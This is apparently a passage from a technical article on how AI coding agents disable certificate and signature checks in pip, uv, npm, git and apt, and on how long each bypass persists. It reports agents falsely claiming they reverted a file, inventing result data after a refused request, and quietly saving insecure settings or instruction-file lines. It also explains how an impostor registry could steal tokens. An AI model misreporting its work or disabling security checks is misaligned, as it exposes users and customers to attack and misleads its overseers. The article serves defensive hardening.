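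Someone may still have looked at these pull requests, because a developer who starts an agent, reads its changes and merges them without comment leaves no trace that the study counts. But the gap also appears among contributors without permission to change the repository themselves, so it doesn't come only from maintainers merging their own agents' work. Across 2,232 pull requests from these contributors, Soualhi and Suleiman found that 82.7% of human-written ones received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agent-written ones.

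The pull requests that merged without outside review did so in a median of about half an hour. This is worrying for an install bypass, because the automated checks that run in that time are likely to pass. If a pipeline used to fail on a certificate error and the change turns off certificate verification, a passing build shows that the bypass works. Ghammam and Almukhtar report that projects merged 61.4% of the agents' build changes, in most cases immediately after the automated checks succeeded and with no further edits by a person.

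In Barrak and colleagues' data, pull requests that openly come from an agent are 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge than human ones, for the same type of change in the same repository. Many other pull requests involve an agent but come from a developer's account, and only a line in one of the commits reveals the agent's part. These merge less often than human ones within the same repository, by 4 points, but more often overall, 87.4% against 78.9%. The overall rate is higher apparently because developers use agents this way mostly in projects that merge nearly everything. Agents' pull requests are also about four times as large as people's, so a reviewer has more lines to read and could miss one that turns off verification.

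These review figures leave out much of the problem. Soualhi and Suleiman class a repository's top-level `pyproject.toml` as maintenance, so adding uv's `allow-insecure-host` there would not count as a deployment change. A bypass in a developer's own pip settings never appears in a pull request. Whether anybody sees it depends on how much freedom the agent has. Under the levels of autonomy described by Jha and colleagues, the user of a supervised agent approves individual commands or risky steps and could notice a `pip config set`, while the user of an autonomous agent sees only the finished result.

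### Whether the agent tells the user

If nobody reviews the change, the agent's own report may be the only warning, and that report isn't always reliable. In 86 of the 547 confirmed failures in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, an agent said it had done or investigated something without evidence that it had. They label these cases "deception" but stress that the word describes the output, not the agent's intent.

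In one of these cases, a developer asked Claude Code to patch a live service by adding new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed `wrangler.toml`, the service's configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and that git showed no changes, but the changes were still there. Anyone who asks an agent to remove a `trusted-host` line should therefore read the file afterwards.

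The issue reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They also probably miss most install bypasses, since people open an issue when something breaks, and a bypass makes the install work. Of the researchers' categories, a stored bypass would fit best under "insecure practices" (41 cases) or "evasive repair" (13 cases), which covers agents that hide an error instead of fixing its cause. The totals don't show how many of these cases involve install checks.

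The way an error reaches a coding agent can affect whether the agent reports it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave an agent six tasks that required it to fetch data from a service, write a result file and test the file. In one version, the service refused access. The researchers ran the agent with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and in some runs their software added a note after the error. The note contained the failed call and its error, a warning that retrying or changing the arguments would not help, and an instruction to tell the user.

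With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file. Without it, the smaller model reported the problem in four of six runs and the larger model in three of six. In the other five runs, the models wrote a result file anyway, and the data in it had to be invented.

It isn't surprising that an agent told to inform the user does so, but wording was only part of the explanation. In a separate test, the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and put the note in an earlier message. One small Llama model then kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." When the note came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

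A tool that runs coding agents could add a similar note to certificate errors, with an instruction to leave verification on and report the failure. This seems worth trying, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work. Both coding models are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and the experiment used only six tasks. More importantly, the agent had no way around the refused access, whereas it can make a certificate error disappear by adding `--trusted-host`. The user then needs to hear about the shortcut, and an agent may be less likely to mention one that worked than a task it couldn't finish. A practical obstacle is that the researchers' software adds no note when a command merely ends with an error code, because that can mean almost anything, and a failed `pip install` may look the same.

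None of these studies measures how often agents leave a persistent bypass behind after an install check fails. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by putting agents in containers behind an inspecting proxy, making the company's CA file available in half the runs, and assigning a task that needs several installs. Comparing every settings file, Dockerfile and pipeline before and after would show how many agents repaired the failure, used a flag, saved a bypass or stopped. The agents' final messages would show how many told the user. Varying the number of installs would also test whether agents move from flags to files because a flag applies to only one command.

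### When the bypass is in the agent's instructions

Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called `AGENTS.md` or, for Claude Code, `CLAUDE.md`. Most agent tools load it at the start of a session and keep it in the model's context throughout, as dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, explain. Such a file might contain this line:

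`Install dependencies with: pip install --trusted-host pypi.org --trusted-host files.pythonhosted.org -r requirements.txt`

Putting the command in this file turns a one-off bypass into a persistent one, because each new agent reads the line and is likely to run the command as written. The bypass doesn't appear in `pip config list`, since pip has no stored exception. The line is part of the repository, so agents also read it on machines that were never behind the company's proxy. A later agent writing a Dockerfile or a CI pipeline may copy the command there too, assuming that is how the project installs packages.

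A developer may add the line to the file with good intentions. Anthropic advises users to update the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and a developer who has watched two agents fail on the same certificate error may write down the command that worked. An agent can also add the line itself. Many tools have a command, generally `/init`, that makes the agent inspect the repository and write a first version of the file. In Codex, OpenAI's prompt for this command tells the agent to include the project's build and test commands, among other things. If a makefile already contains `--trusted-host`, the agent may well copy it into the file.

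dos Santos and colleagues call it "Init Fossilization" when a project keeps such a generated file without reviewing or updating it. By then the original error is gone, and so is any mention of the proxy that caused it. A later agent sees only an instruction and has little reason to question it. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old `CLAUDE.md` instead of looking at the code in use. It wrongly concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. This is a single incident, but it shows how an agent can prefer an old note to evidence it could have checked.

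People don't seem to discuss these files much. dos Santos and colleagues found 383 pull requests that changed the instruction files of 100 popular projects, and only 17 contained a relevant discussion of the file between people. Reviewers may have read the others without commenting, and many of the changes were probably trivial. Still, the researchers classed 42% of the files as bloated, using a threshold of 200 lines, and one install command is easy to overlook in a file that long.

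An agent's permission settings can make a bypass easier to save. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups and found that 67 (2.5%) approve very broad classes of command in advance. One example is `Bash(python:*)`, which lets Claude Code run any command that starts with `python`. Unless another rule intervenes, that includes `python -m pip config set global.trusted-host pypi.org`, so the agent can make the bypass permanent without prompting the user. The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tools, so the figure may differ elsewhere.

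The same study found that 260 setups, or 9.8%, start an add-on tool for the agent from a package with no fixed version, typically with `npx`, npm's command for fetching and starting a package. If someone has turned off certificate verification in npm's settings, new downloads of these tools skip that check too. An altered package would then run as one of the agent's tools, with whatever access the agent gives it.

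Adding a rule such as "never disable certificate verification" to the instruction file doesn't cancel an install command that disables it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude may pick one arbitrarily when two rules contradict each other, so the old command has to be removed. It can be replaced with the location of the company's CA certificate and an instruction to stop and report the error if verification still fails, so that later agents repeat the repair.

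## Changes to pip, npm and git settings

When an agent saves a bypass, it often runs one command, such as `npm config set strict-ssl false`, without specifying which file to change. The default file differs between tools, and so does the meaning of "global", which makes it easy to misjudge how widely a setting applies.

| Command | File it changes by default | File it changes with `--global` |
|---|---|---|
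| `pip config set global.trusted-host pypi.org` | The active Python environment's file if there is one, otherwise the user's | The machine-wide file |
| `npm config set strict-ssl false` | The user's `.npmrc` | The file that belongs to that npm installation |
| `git config set http.sslVerify false` | The current repository's `.git/config` | The user's file |

An agent that runs the npm command while working on one project turns off certificate verification for all of that developer's projects. The git command affects only the repository where the agent runs it. In the pip command, as in the earlier `global.cert` example, `global` is a section heading in the configuration file and is unrelated to the `--global` option.

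The next table lists where a bypass can be on a Linux machine. In each column, a lower row overrides the ones above it.

| Level | pip | npm | git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or installation | `/etc/pip.conf` | `$PREFIX/etc/npmrc` | `/etc/gitconfig` |
| User | `~/.config/pip/pip.conf` | `~/.npmrc` | `~/.gitconfig` |
| Environment, project or repository | `$VIRTUAL_ENV/pip.conf` | `.npmrc` next to `package.json` | `.git/config` |
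| Environment variable | `PIP_TRUSTED_HOST` | `npm_config_strict_ssl` | `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` |

The project's `.npmrc` is the only one of these files that normally reaches other people through the repository. None of the three tools (pip, npm and git) lets a user set an end date for an exception.

### pip and uv

Pip's `trusted-host` setting turns off certificate verification only for the hosts it lists, and pip has no setting that turns it off for all hosts. A name without a port number covers every port on that host but none of its subdomains. If the problem is with a company's own package server, an agent can list only that server, and pip will still verify PyPI's certificate.

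Most advice doesn't address that case. ShellHacks' *Pip Install*, a typical help page, recommends a settings file that trusts both `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. One reader commented that the real cause had been a wrong system date, and that `--trusted-host` had got round the problem anyway. The bypass works for almost any certificate error, so you can't tell from a successful install what was wrong.

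According to pip's documentation, each configuration file overrides values from the files read before it, so when several files set `trusted-host`, pip uses only the last list. Suppose a user's file lists the two PyPI hosts, and the file in one project's environment lists only `mirror.example.com`. While that environment is active, pip verifies PyPI again. Setting `PIP_TRUSTED_HOST` would replace both lists.

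In pip's configuration files, a value under `[install]` applies only to `pip install` and overrides a value under `[global]`, even if the `[global]` value is in a file that pip reads later. If an agent corrects the `[global]` section in an environment's file, an `[install]` line in the user's file may therefore still override the correction.

A `--trusted-host` flag adds to whatever list is in force, and pip has no flag that takes a host off it. To run one install without any stored exceptions, a user can point pip at an empty file:

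`PIP_CONFIG_FILE=/dev/null python -m pip install requests`

Setting `PIP_CONFIG_FILE` to `/dev/null` stops pip from loading any of its settings files. pip then ignores any `cert` setting stored in them, so an install behind a TLS-inspecting proxy may fail because pip lacks the company's CA certificate. An exported `PIP_TRUSTED_HOST` still applies.

The environment-level `pip.conf` is usually the least harmful place for a stored exception, because it disappears when somebody deletes the environment. But if no virtual environment is active, pip looks for that file in the root of the Python installation, where it affects everyone who uses that copy of Python.

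Pip doesn't look for settings in the project folder. If an agent commits a `pip.conf` at the top of the repository, the file does nothing until somebody copies it elsewhere or names it in `PIP_CONFIG_FILE`. A requirements file is another matter:

```
--trusted-host pypi.org
--trusted-host files.pythonhosted.org
requests
```

Anyone who installs from this file, either directly with `pip install -r requirements.txt` or through a `-r` line in their own requirements file, skips certificate verification for both hosts. The exception applies to the whole command, including packages listed in other files, and pip has no setting that lets users refuse it. People who install the package from PyPI are unaffected, because a published package lists its dependencies in metadata that can't contain pip options.

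Pip has fully supported trusted hosts in requirements files since June 2019, when its developers merged a change to handle them. The same change makes pip log each trusted host it takes from a file, along with the line it came from. A bypass in a requirements file is therefore easier to notice than one in a settings file, at least for somebody who reads the output of a successful install.

People often mean such exceptions to be temporary. Dostoievski Batista, a developer at the software company Wind River, added `--trusted-host` to an image's install command so that pip could fetch a package from one host "until we update the base image". A colleague then copied the commit to another branch. Whoever updates the base image now has to remember to remove the flag from both branches.

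The equivalent setting in uv, `allow-insecure-host`, also takes a list of hosts. It can be set in a project's `pyproject.toml` or `uv.toml`, in a user's or machine's `uv.toml`, or in the environment variable `UV_INSECURE_HOST`. Unlike pip, uv combines the lists from project, user and machine files, so a project can't cancel an exception in a developer's own settings. uv also ignores pip's files and variables, so an agent that switches from pip to uv after saving a `trusted-host` line will get the certificate error again and may save a second bypass.

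### npm

npm's `strict-ssl` has no list of hosts. Setting it to `false` turns off certificate verification for all of npm's requests to registries, public or private. Suppose a company has an internal registry with an expired certificate and uses the public registry for everything else. If an agent turns off `strict-ssl` to reach the internal one, public downloads go unverified too. npm's documentation lists the settings that users can tie to a single registry, and the list includes `cafile` but not `strict-ssl`. In this respect the repair can be narrower than the bypass.

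npm uses the same kind of connection to a registry for installing packages, logging in and publishing. By default, whenever someone installs packages, npm also sends the registry information about the project's dependencies for a security audit. An impostor registry could reply that it had found no vulnerabilities.

npm takes a setting from the first of these places that defines it: a command-line flag, an environment variable, the project's `.npmrc`, the user's `.npmrc`, and the global one. If `strict-ssl=false` is committed in the project's file, a developer can't override it in their own and would need the flag or the variable. A team can commit `strict-ssl=true` so that installs in that project ignore any `strict-ssl=false` an agent has left in a user's file.

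Everyone who clones or forks the project gets its `.npmrc`, as do its build machines. People who install the published package do not inherit the setting, because npm reads the project file only from the root of the project in which it is running. npm also ignores that file for `npm install -g`, which installs a tool for use outside any one project. A global install can therefore fail with the certificate error even when installs inside the project work, and the agent may then change the user's `.npmrc`.

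A flag on one npm command can affect more processes than the equivalent pip flag. npm passes most of its settings as environment variables to the scripts it runs, and its documentation does not mark `strict-ssl` as an exception. If a package's install script starts npm again, the second npm also skips verification. In the earlier tox example, pip's flag did not reach the pip that tox started. An agent using npm therefore has less reason to save the setting.

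The command that saves this setting can also end up in an agent's instructions. lintai checks files that guide AI agents, and its *AI markdown* documents a rule that flags `npm config set strict-ssl false` and its pnpm and yarn equivalents. Such a line does more lasting damage than the `pip install --trusted-host` line discussed earlier, because each agent that follows it changes the user-level config file on its own machine, and deleting the line from the repository doesn't undo those changes. The rule looks only for the config command in instruction files, so it would miss `strict-ssl=false` in a committed `.npmrc`.

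### Node's variable for all TLS connections

Developers sometimes fix npm errors with a setting for Node.js rather than npm. BoostSecurity's code-checking rule *Ensure Node performs TLS validation* warns that `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` disables certificate validation for any HTTPS request. The variable changes the default for every TLS connection that the Node process opens, but a program can override it for a particular connection by setting the `rejectUnauthorized` option.

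npm normally sets that option itself, from `strict-ssl`. The variable alone may therefore leave npm's registry check on, while it turns off the checks in Node programs that install scripts start. An agent could try the variable, see the same error, add `strict-ssl=false` and leave both behind. The variable would be the worse of the two and would have contributed nothing to the install.

The variable is worse because it affects more than package installs. For example, a web application that calls a payment provider and a login service will accept any certificate for either one if the variable is in its environment, unless the application's code sets the option. This puts the data of the application's customers at risk, though they have no connection with the install that failed.

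How long the variable lasts depends on where it is set. In a terminal session, it disappears when the session closes. In a shell profile, it applies to every Node program that the user starts from a new shell. It can also be in a start script in `package.json`, which everyone who clones the project receives, or in a `.env` file. Node.js reads such files when a user starts it with `--env-file`, and teams often copy them between machines. Node prints a warning when the variable disables verification, but people soon stop noticing a line that appears at every start.

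### git

git's setting is `http.sslVerify`. According to Git's *http.adoc*, it controls certificate verification for both fetching and pushing over HTTPS. It doesn't affect SSH addresses, which use a different way of identifying the server. It does affect some package installs, because pip calls git to fetch any package whose address starts with `git+https://`. For those downloads git's setting decides, and pip's `trusted-host` has no effect.

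An exception can cover a single server:

```
[http "https://git.example.com"]
	sslVerify = false
```

git compares the protocol, host and port in such an entry with the address in the command, and then the path, so an exception can be as narrow as one repository. An asterisk in the host name stands for one level of subdomain. This gives git the finest control of the three tools, and an agent that must store an exception has little excuse for leaving out the address.

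An entry for an address beats a general one, in whichever file it is. With the lines above in a user's file, a plain `http.sslVerify=true` in the repository changes nothing for `git.example.com`. Someone who wants verification back for one command has to name the address again:

`git -c http.https://git.example.com/.sslVerify=true fetch`

Git matches the setting against the address the user gave and ignores redirects. By default, it follows a redirect on the first request and sends the rest of that operation to the new location. If verification is off for `git.example.com` and that server redirects git to another one, verification apparently stays off for the second server too, even though nobody named it.

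The environment variable `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` overrides all of this. In *environ* (2022), a patch to git's manual prompted by a user's bug report, the maintainer Junio Hamano explained that the variable disables verification whenever it is set, whatever its value. Another developer, brian m. carlson (2022), confirmed that neither `0` nor `false` turns the variable off. An agent that runs `export GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY=false` to restore verification therefore disables it. It has to run `unset GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` instead.

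Cloning a repository doesn't copy its git settings. Git's documentation gives this as a reason why cloning an untrusted repository is generally safe, since some settings and hooks can run shell commands. But a copy of the whole folder, or an archive of it, includes `.git/config`. A committed setup script that runs `git config` can also apply settings for anyone who runs it.

A repository's Git settings may affect more work than the agent expects. Developers who run several agents at once often give each a worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository. Unless the user has turned on an extension for per-worktree settings, Git uses one shared settings file for all of them, even with the `--worktree` option. If one agent saves `http.sslVerify=false`, the others also stop verifying TLS certificates, and their sessions contain no record of the change.

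### The two clone commands

These commands differ only in the position of `-c`:

```
git -c http.sslVerify=false clone https://git.example.com/tools.git
git clone -c http.sslVerify=false https://git.example.com/tools.git
```

In the first command, `-c` is an option of git itself and sets a value for that command only. git downloads the repository without verifying the server's certificate and doesn't save the setting. When the developer later runs `git pull`, git checks the certificate, and the pull fails with the original error if nobody has fixed the cause.

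In the second, `-c` belongs to `clone`, where it is short for `--config`. According to Git's manual, this writes the setting into the new repository before git fetches anything from the server. The clone succeeds just as the first one did, but `.git/config` now contains:

```
[http]
	sslVerify = false
```

The next morning's pull works, as does every fetch and push after it. The entry names no address, so it also applies to servers that had nothing to do with the error. Suppose that some months later the developer adds a copy of the project on GitHub and pushes to it:

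```
git remote add github https://github.com/example/tools.git
git push github main
```

git sends this push, and the developer's GitHub login, without checking that the other end is GitHub. An agent that had written `-c http.https://git.example.com/.sslVerify=false` in the clone command would have left GitHub out of it, though the exception for the company's server would still be permanent.

The second form doesn't apply to submodules, which are repositories nested inside another. According to the manual, `git clone --recurse-submodules` clones them with their default settings, so submodules on the same server fail with the certificate error. The first form does reach them, because git passes its own `-c` settings to the git processes it starts. An agent that began with the second form would have a reason to move on to `git config --global`, even though the first form would have worked for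 the whole clone and left no setting behind.

### What a lock file still catches

Turning off certificate verification leaves hash checks on. Suppose a developer's user-level `.npmrc` contains `strict-ssl=false`, an attacker is impersonating the npm registry, and the project has a complete `package-lock.json` from before the attack. The developer runs `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lock file lists. If the attacker sends an altered archive, its hash won't match the recorded one, and npm will stop with an integrity error instead of installing it.

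This protection doesn't cover a package the developer adds later. npm has no recorded hash for the package, so it accepts the hash in the impostor's description, which matches the altered archive, and writes it to the lock file. The same happens when the developer updates a package, because the new version needs a new hash.

If the lock file still gives the normal registry address, the first colleague to install from it with verification on will download the genuine archive and get an integrity error, because the recorded hash is wrong. The error appears on the machine with the correct settings, and somebody in a hurry may assume the lock file is corrupt and delete it. Regenerating the file on that machine would record the right hash, but regenerating it on the machine with verification off could bring the wrong one back.

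A more careful attacker could avoid the integrity error. The registry's description of a package includes a download address, which npm records in the lock file. Someone impersonating the registry could supply an address on their own server, with a valid certificate for that server's name. Colleagues would then download the altered archive from there with verification on, and the hash would match. By default, npm redirects recorded addresses to the configured registry only if they point to npm's public registry. Setting `replace-registry-host` to `always` redirects them whatever the host, which should bring the integrity error back. A reviewer could also notice an unfamiliar host in the lock file, but the diff may run to thousands of lines and go unread.

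pip's hashes have the same weakness on a first install, as the earlier example of copying hashes from pip's own output showed. A requirements file with hashes usually contains no download addresses, though, so it can't send colleagues to another server in this way. uv's lock file does record addresses.

Someone impersonating the registry can attack a developer without altering any file. When the developer asks for updates, the impostor can leave the newest release out of the list and offer an older one with a known security hole. The old archive is genuine, so its hash and the registry's signature are both valid. A lock file limits this by fixing versions, but a developer who wants to upgrade can't learn from it that a newer version exists.

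git has a rough equivalent of a lock file. A commit's ID depends on its contents and history, so an impostor can't change an existing commit without changing its ID. But the server decides which commit is the latest on a branch. During an unverified `git pull`, an impostor could add a malicious commit on top of the real history, and the pull would look like any other. Submodules are safer, because the outer repository records the exact commit for each one. Cloning with `--remote-submodules` gives that up and takes whatever the submodule's branch currently points to.

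With `package-lock=false` in an `.npmrc`, npm ignores the lock file when installing. Combined with `strict-ssl=false`, this setting removes the last check that doesn't depend on the network, so an agent or reviewer who finds either setting should look for the other.

### Login tokens

Hashes don't protect the login tokens that a tool sends, and how an impostor can obtain one differs from tool to tool. npm stores each token with the address of its registry, so that it will "never send credentials to the wrong host". Without certificate verification, npm can't confirm that it has reached the real registry, so it sends the token to any machine that answers under the registry's hostname. A developer who once logged in to publish a package is exposed during ordinary installs too, because npm attaches the token to those requests.

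git normally makes its first request without credentials and sends them only when the server asks for a login. An impostor can ask for one even if the repository is public. Many developers use a credential helper, a program that stores passwords and supplies them to git. If it holds a token for that host, git sends the token without showing a prompt, so cloning a public repository can give away access to private ones.

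pip may have a user name and password in the address of a private index, often in the same settings file as `trusted-host`. Here the form of the address makes a difference. If it starts with `https://`, the connection is still encrypted, and a thief has to pose as the server. If it starts with `http://`, which `trusted-host` also permits, anyone who can listen to the traffic can read the password.

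What a thief can do with a stolen npm token depends on how the token was set up. npm lets users make a token read-only, restrict it to certain packages or have it expire after a number of days. It also offers tokens for automated publishing that bypass two-factor authentication. A thief with one of these could publish a new version of the developer's package, and that version would pass install checks even for users who have never disabled any.

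A stolen token may work for months, so anyone who removes a stored bypass should consider replacing the tokens that the tool sent while the bypass was in place.

### The variants from narrowest to widest

The table first lists bypasses that last for only one command. Stored bypasses follow, ordered by how many people each one affects and then by how many connections it leaves unverified. This order can mislead an individual developer, because the Node variable in their own shell profile exposes far more of their traffic than a committed requirements file that trusts one internal server.

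| Bypass | Connections without verification | Who is affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pip install --trusted-host` | The named hosts | One user | One command |
| `git -c http.sslVerify=false clone` | The clone and its submodules | One user | One command |
| `npm install --strict-ssl=false` | All registries, also for npm commands in install scripts | One user | One command |
| `trusted-host` in a virtual environment's `pip.conf` | The named hosts | Whoever uses that environment | Until someone removes the line or rebuilds the environment |
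| `git clone -c http.sslVerify=false` | All HTTPS remotes of the new repository | Whoever works in that copy, worktrees included | Until someone removes the line or deletes the copy |
| `trusted-host` in the user's `pip.conf` | The named hosts | One user, in all projects | Until someone removes the line |
| `strict-ssl=false` in the user's `.npmrc` | All registries | One user, except in projects that set it to `true` | Until someone removes the line |
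| `http.sslVerify=false` in `~/.gitconfig` | All HTTPS repositories | One user, except in repositories that set it to `true` | Until someone removes the line |
| `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` in a shell profile | All TLS connections for which a Node program keeps the default | One user, and the customers of any application they run this way | Until someone removes the line and restarts the programs |
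| Any of these tools' machine-wide files | The same as in the user's file | Every user of the machine or installation | Until an administrator removes the line |
| `--trusted-host` in a requirements file, or `allow-insecure-host` in `pyproject.toml` | The named hosts | Everyone who installs from the project with pip or uv respectively | Until the line is gone from every branch and copy |
| `strict-ssl=false` in the project's `.npmrc` | All registries | Everyone who runs npm in a copy of the project | Until the line is gone from every branch and copy |

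## Changes to apt sources and package signature checks

apt depends much less on certificate verification than pip and npm do, because it checks the signature on its package list even over plain HTTP. An agent that turns off certificate verification in apt gives up fairly little. If it turns off the signature check, it gives up nearly everything.

### How one signature covers every package

An apt repository has a release file, which lists the hashes of its package indexes. Each index lists packages and their hashes. The repository's owner signs only the release file. When someone installs `curl` from Debian, apt makes three checks:

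1. The signature on the release file must come from a key that the machine already accepts.
2. The index must match its hash in the release file.
3. The downloaded package must match its hash in the index.

If an attacker alters the package, it fails the last check. Changing the hash in the index to match makes the index fail its own check, and changing the release file as well breaks the signature. The attacker doesn't have Debian's private key and so can't sign the altered release file. The matching public key comes with the operating system, and according to APT's manual, a default installation has every key it needs for the default repositories.

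Apt's signature check doesn't depend on the connection. Allbery (2021) explains in *Use https for {deb,security}.debian.org by default* that apt may download a malicious package over HTTP but will then refuse to install it because the hash doesn't match. The signature also protects against a compromised mirror, one of the many servers that hold copies of Debian's packages. An HTTPS certificate can't do that, because the compromised mirror's certificate is still genuine. Neither check helps if an attacker takes over the master server or steals the signing key.

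HTTPS is still worth having because it hides some of what a machine downloads and limits who can exploit a bug in apt itself. The bug report *Ubuntu's reliance solely on PGP signatures for package and .iso download* lists flaws that let attackers run code through apt, and notes that HTTPS mirrors would have mitigated at least one in every long-term Ubuntu release since 10.04. One of these flaws, CVE-2019-3462, let someone on the network route make apt accept false hash results for a package. Steiner (2021), in *Debian over HTTPS*, reports that all of Debian's official repositories now support HTTPS.

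### Exceptions for one source

apt's list of sources is in `/etc/apt/sources.list` and the directory `/etc/apt/sources.list.d/`. These files apply to the whole machine, and changing them takes administrator rights, which an agent in a container often has. This line turns off the signature check for one repository:

`deb [trusted=yes] https://packages.example.com/debian stable main`

According to APT's *sources.list* manual page, `trusted=yes` makes apt trust a source even if it fails authentication, so the option should be used only "in a local and trusted context (if at all)". With the option set, apt still compares hashes, but anyone who can supply a false release file can also supply matching hashes.

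An exception for one source can affect any package on the machine. Unless someone has restricted the repository, it can offer a higher version of a system library, which apt may install at the next upgrade. Installation scripts run as root, so a single altered package is enough to give an attacker control of the machine.

A weaker option, `allow-insecure=yes`, lets apt load an unsigned package list with a warning. apt then asks for confirmation before it installs anything from that list. Agents and scripts usually add `-y` to avoid such questions, but according to APT's manual for `apt-get`, the command then aborts if it can't authenticate a package. `allow-insecure=yes` therefore isn't enough for an unattended install, and an agent that starts with it will probably move on to `trusted=yes`.

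The one-off route takes two different flags:

```
apt-get update --allow-insecure-repositories
apt-get install -y --allow-unauthenticated example-tool
```

Each flag applies to all sources, but only for that command, so the next ordinary `apt-get update` fails again. The manual recommends `trusted=yes` over `--allow-unauthenticated` because it is limited to one source. This makes sense for a local folder of packages that nobody will ever sign. But when an agent needs one package once, `trusted=yes` leaves that source exempt from signature checks until someone removes the setting.

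Confusion between the two flags has led at least one person to use the stored setting. In *apt-secure ignoring allow-unauthenticated during apt-update*, an Ubuntu user, dundir, describes adding a local repository and running `apt-get --allow-unauthenticated update`, which didn't help. After spending what dundir says was a lot of time on the problem, dundir found that `trusted=yes` worked. An apt developer, David Kalnischkies, replied that the flag only skips the confirmation before an install, and that updates need `--allow-insecure-repositories`. An agent could easily make the same mistake, especially since much older advice dates from when `apt-get update` only warned about unsigned repositories.

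### Exceptions for the whole machine

An agent can also store both flags in `/etc/apt/apt.conf`, or in a file in `/etc/apt/apt.conf.d/`:

```
Acquire::AllowInsecureRepositories "true";
APT::Get::AllowUnauthenticated "true";
```

With the first line alone, apt loads unsigned package lists from any source but still prompts for confirmation before installing from them. The second line removes that prompt. Together, the two lines have the same effect as setting `trusted=yes` on every unsigned source, including any added later.

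apt continues to verify repositories that have a valid signature, so these lines may look harmless on a machine that uses only Debian's own. But an attacker on the route could leave the signature out. apt has a defence against this: if a repository was signed at the last update and now isn't, apt reports an error even when the settings allow unsigned repositories. A separate setting, `Acquire::AllowDowngradeToInsecureRepositories`, removes that defence. Debian's *apt.conf.5.xml*, the source of the manual page for these settings, includes the warning "You almost certainly never want to enable this."

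The defence works only if apt still has a record of the earlier signature. apt's `distclean` command, meant for preparing images, deletes the downloaded lists but keeps the release files for security reasons. Many Dockerfiles run `rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*`, which deletes the release files too. A later build from such an image could then accept an unsigned copy of Debian's repository if the two lines above are in effect.

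### Certificates and expiry dates

The setting `Acquire::https::Verify-Peer "false";` turns off certificate verification for all of apt's HTTPS sources. Adding a host name, as in `Acquire::https::packages.example.com::Verify-Peer`, limits the change to one server. Setting `Verify-Host` to false skips only the comparison between the server's name and the name in its certificate. According to APT's page on HTTPS, turning off `Verify-Peer` removes all the security that HTTPS provides.

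For a public repository with signature checks on, turning off apt's certificate check leaves the user roughly as protected as plain HTTP would. The risk is greater when the repository requires a login, because apt may send the password to an impostor. It is also much greater alongside `trusted=yes`, because with the signature check off, only the certificate ties the download to the right server, as in an ordinary pip install with no local hashes. An agent or reviewer who finds one of these two settings should look for the other.

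A repository's release file can include an expiry date, after which apt rejects it. This limits how long an attacker impersonating the repository can hide new releases by serving an old but validly signed package list, the trick described earlier for npm. `Acquire::Check-Valid-Until "false";` removes that limit, although an attacker still can't get apt to install a package that the repository's owner never signed. The setting makes no difference for repositories that declare no expiry date, because apt accepts their lists indefinitely by default.

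A repository for an old release may have stopped updating for good, which is a legitimate reason to skip the expiry check. The exception should still be set only on that source, with `Check-Valid-Until: no`. Kalnischkies (2015), in *add sources.list Check-Valid-Until and Valid-Until-{Max,Min} options*, added this option so that users would not have to turn the check off for all sources. For a mirror that is just slow to update, `Valid-Until-Min` extends the accepted period but keeps a limit.

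The table lists the bypasses roughly from most to least severe. The two machine-wide settings together are worse than `trusted=yes` on any machine with several unsigned sources, but `trusted=yes` takes full effect without a second setting.

| Stored setting | Scope | What apt accepts | One-command form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `trusted=yes` | One source | Unauthenticated lists and packages, without asking | The two flags below, one for each step |
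| `allow-insecure=yes` | One source | Unsigned lists, but it asks before installing | `apt-get update --allow-insecure-repositories`, for all sources |
| `Acquire::AllowInsecureRepositories "true";` | Whole machine | The same, from any source | The same flag |
| `APT::Get::AllowUnauthenticated "true";` | Whole machine | Packages from unauthenticated lists already loaded, without asking | `apt-get install --allow-unauthenticated` |
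| `Acquire::https::Verify-Peer "false";` | All HTTPS sources, or one host if named | Any server certificate | `-o Acquire::https::Verify-Peer=false` |
| `Acquire::Check-Valid-Until "false";` | Whole machine; one source with `Check-Valid-Until: no` | Expired package lists | `-o Acquire::Check-Valid-Until=false` |

The `-o` option sets any apt configuration value for one command and overrides apt's configuration files. An agent that uses it to skip certificate verification has to pass it to both `update` and `install`, since each opens its own connections.

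### What usually triggers the bypass

The most common signature error contains `NO_PUBKEY` and a key ID. It means apt has no accepted key matching the signature, typically because someone added a third-party repository without its key. Sometimes the key is present but apt can't use it, because the file has the wrong extension or apt's system user, `_apt`, can't read it. Text-format keys need the extension `.asc` and binary keys need `.gpg`. Renaming the file or correcting its permissions fixes the error in these cases.

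If the error concerns Debian's own repository, the machine probably has an outdated `debian-archive-keyring`, the package that supplies Debian's keys. Updating that package or starting from a newer image fixes the error.

Certificate errors mostly occur with third-party HTTPS sources, either in a minimal image without CA certificates or behind an inspecting proxy. apt uses the system's trust store, so the CA repairs described earlier fix these errors without any change to apt's settings. A system clock that is behind causes a different error, because apt by default rejects a release file dated more than ten seconds in the future. An agent may respond by turning off `Check-Date`, which also disables the expiry check, when it should set the clock instead.

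Archived releases can fail for several reasons, including an expired signing key. In a thread on the Russian forum Unixforum, Debian 8 ("jessie") fails with `KEYEXPIRED 1587841717`, where the number is 25 April 2020 in seconds since 1970. Turning off `Check-Valid-Until` doesn't help with an expired key, so the user tried `trusted=yes`. Moving to a supported release is better, because an archived one no longer gets security fixes. If a task needs the old packages, an agent could use `trusted=yes` for that source in a disposable container, over HTTPS with certificate verification on. Before version 1.5, apt needed an extra package to use HTTPS, so this won't work in an image as old as jessie until that package is installed.

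### Adding a key for one repository

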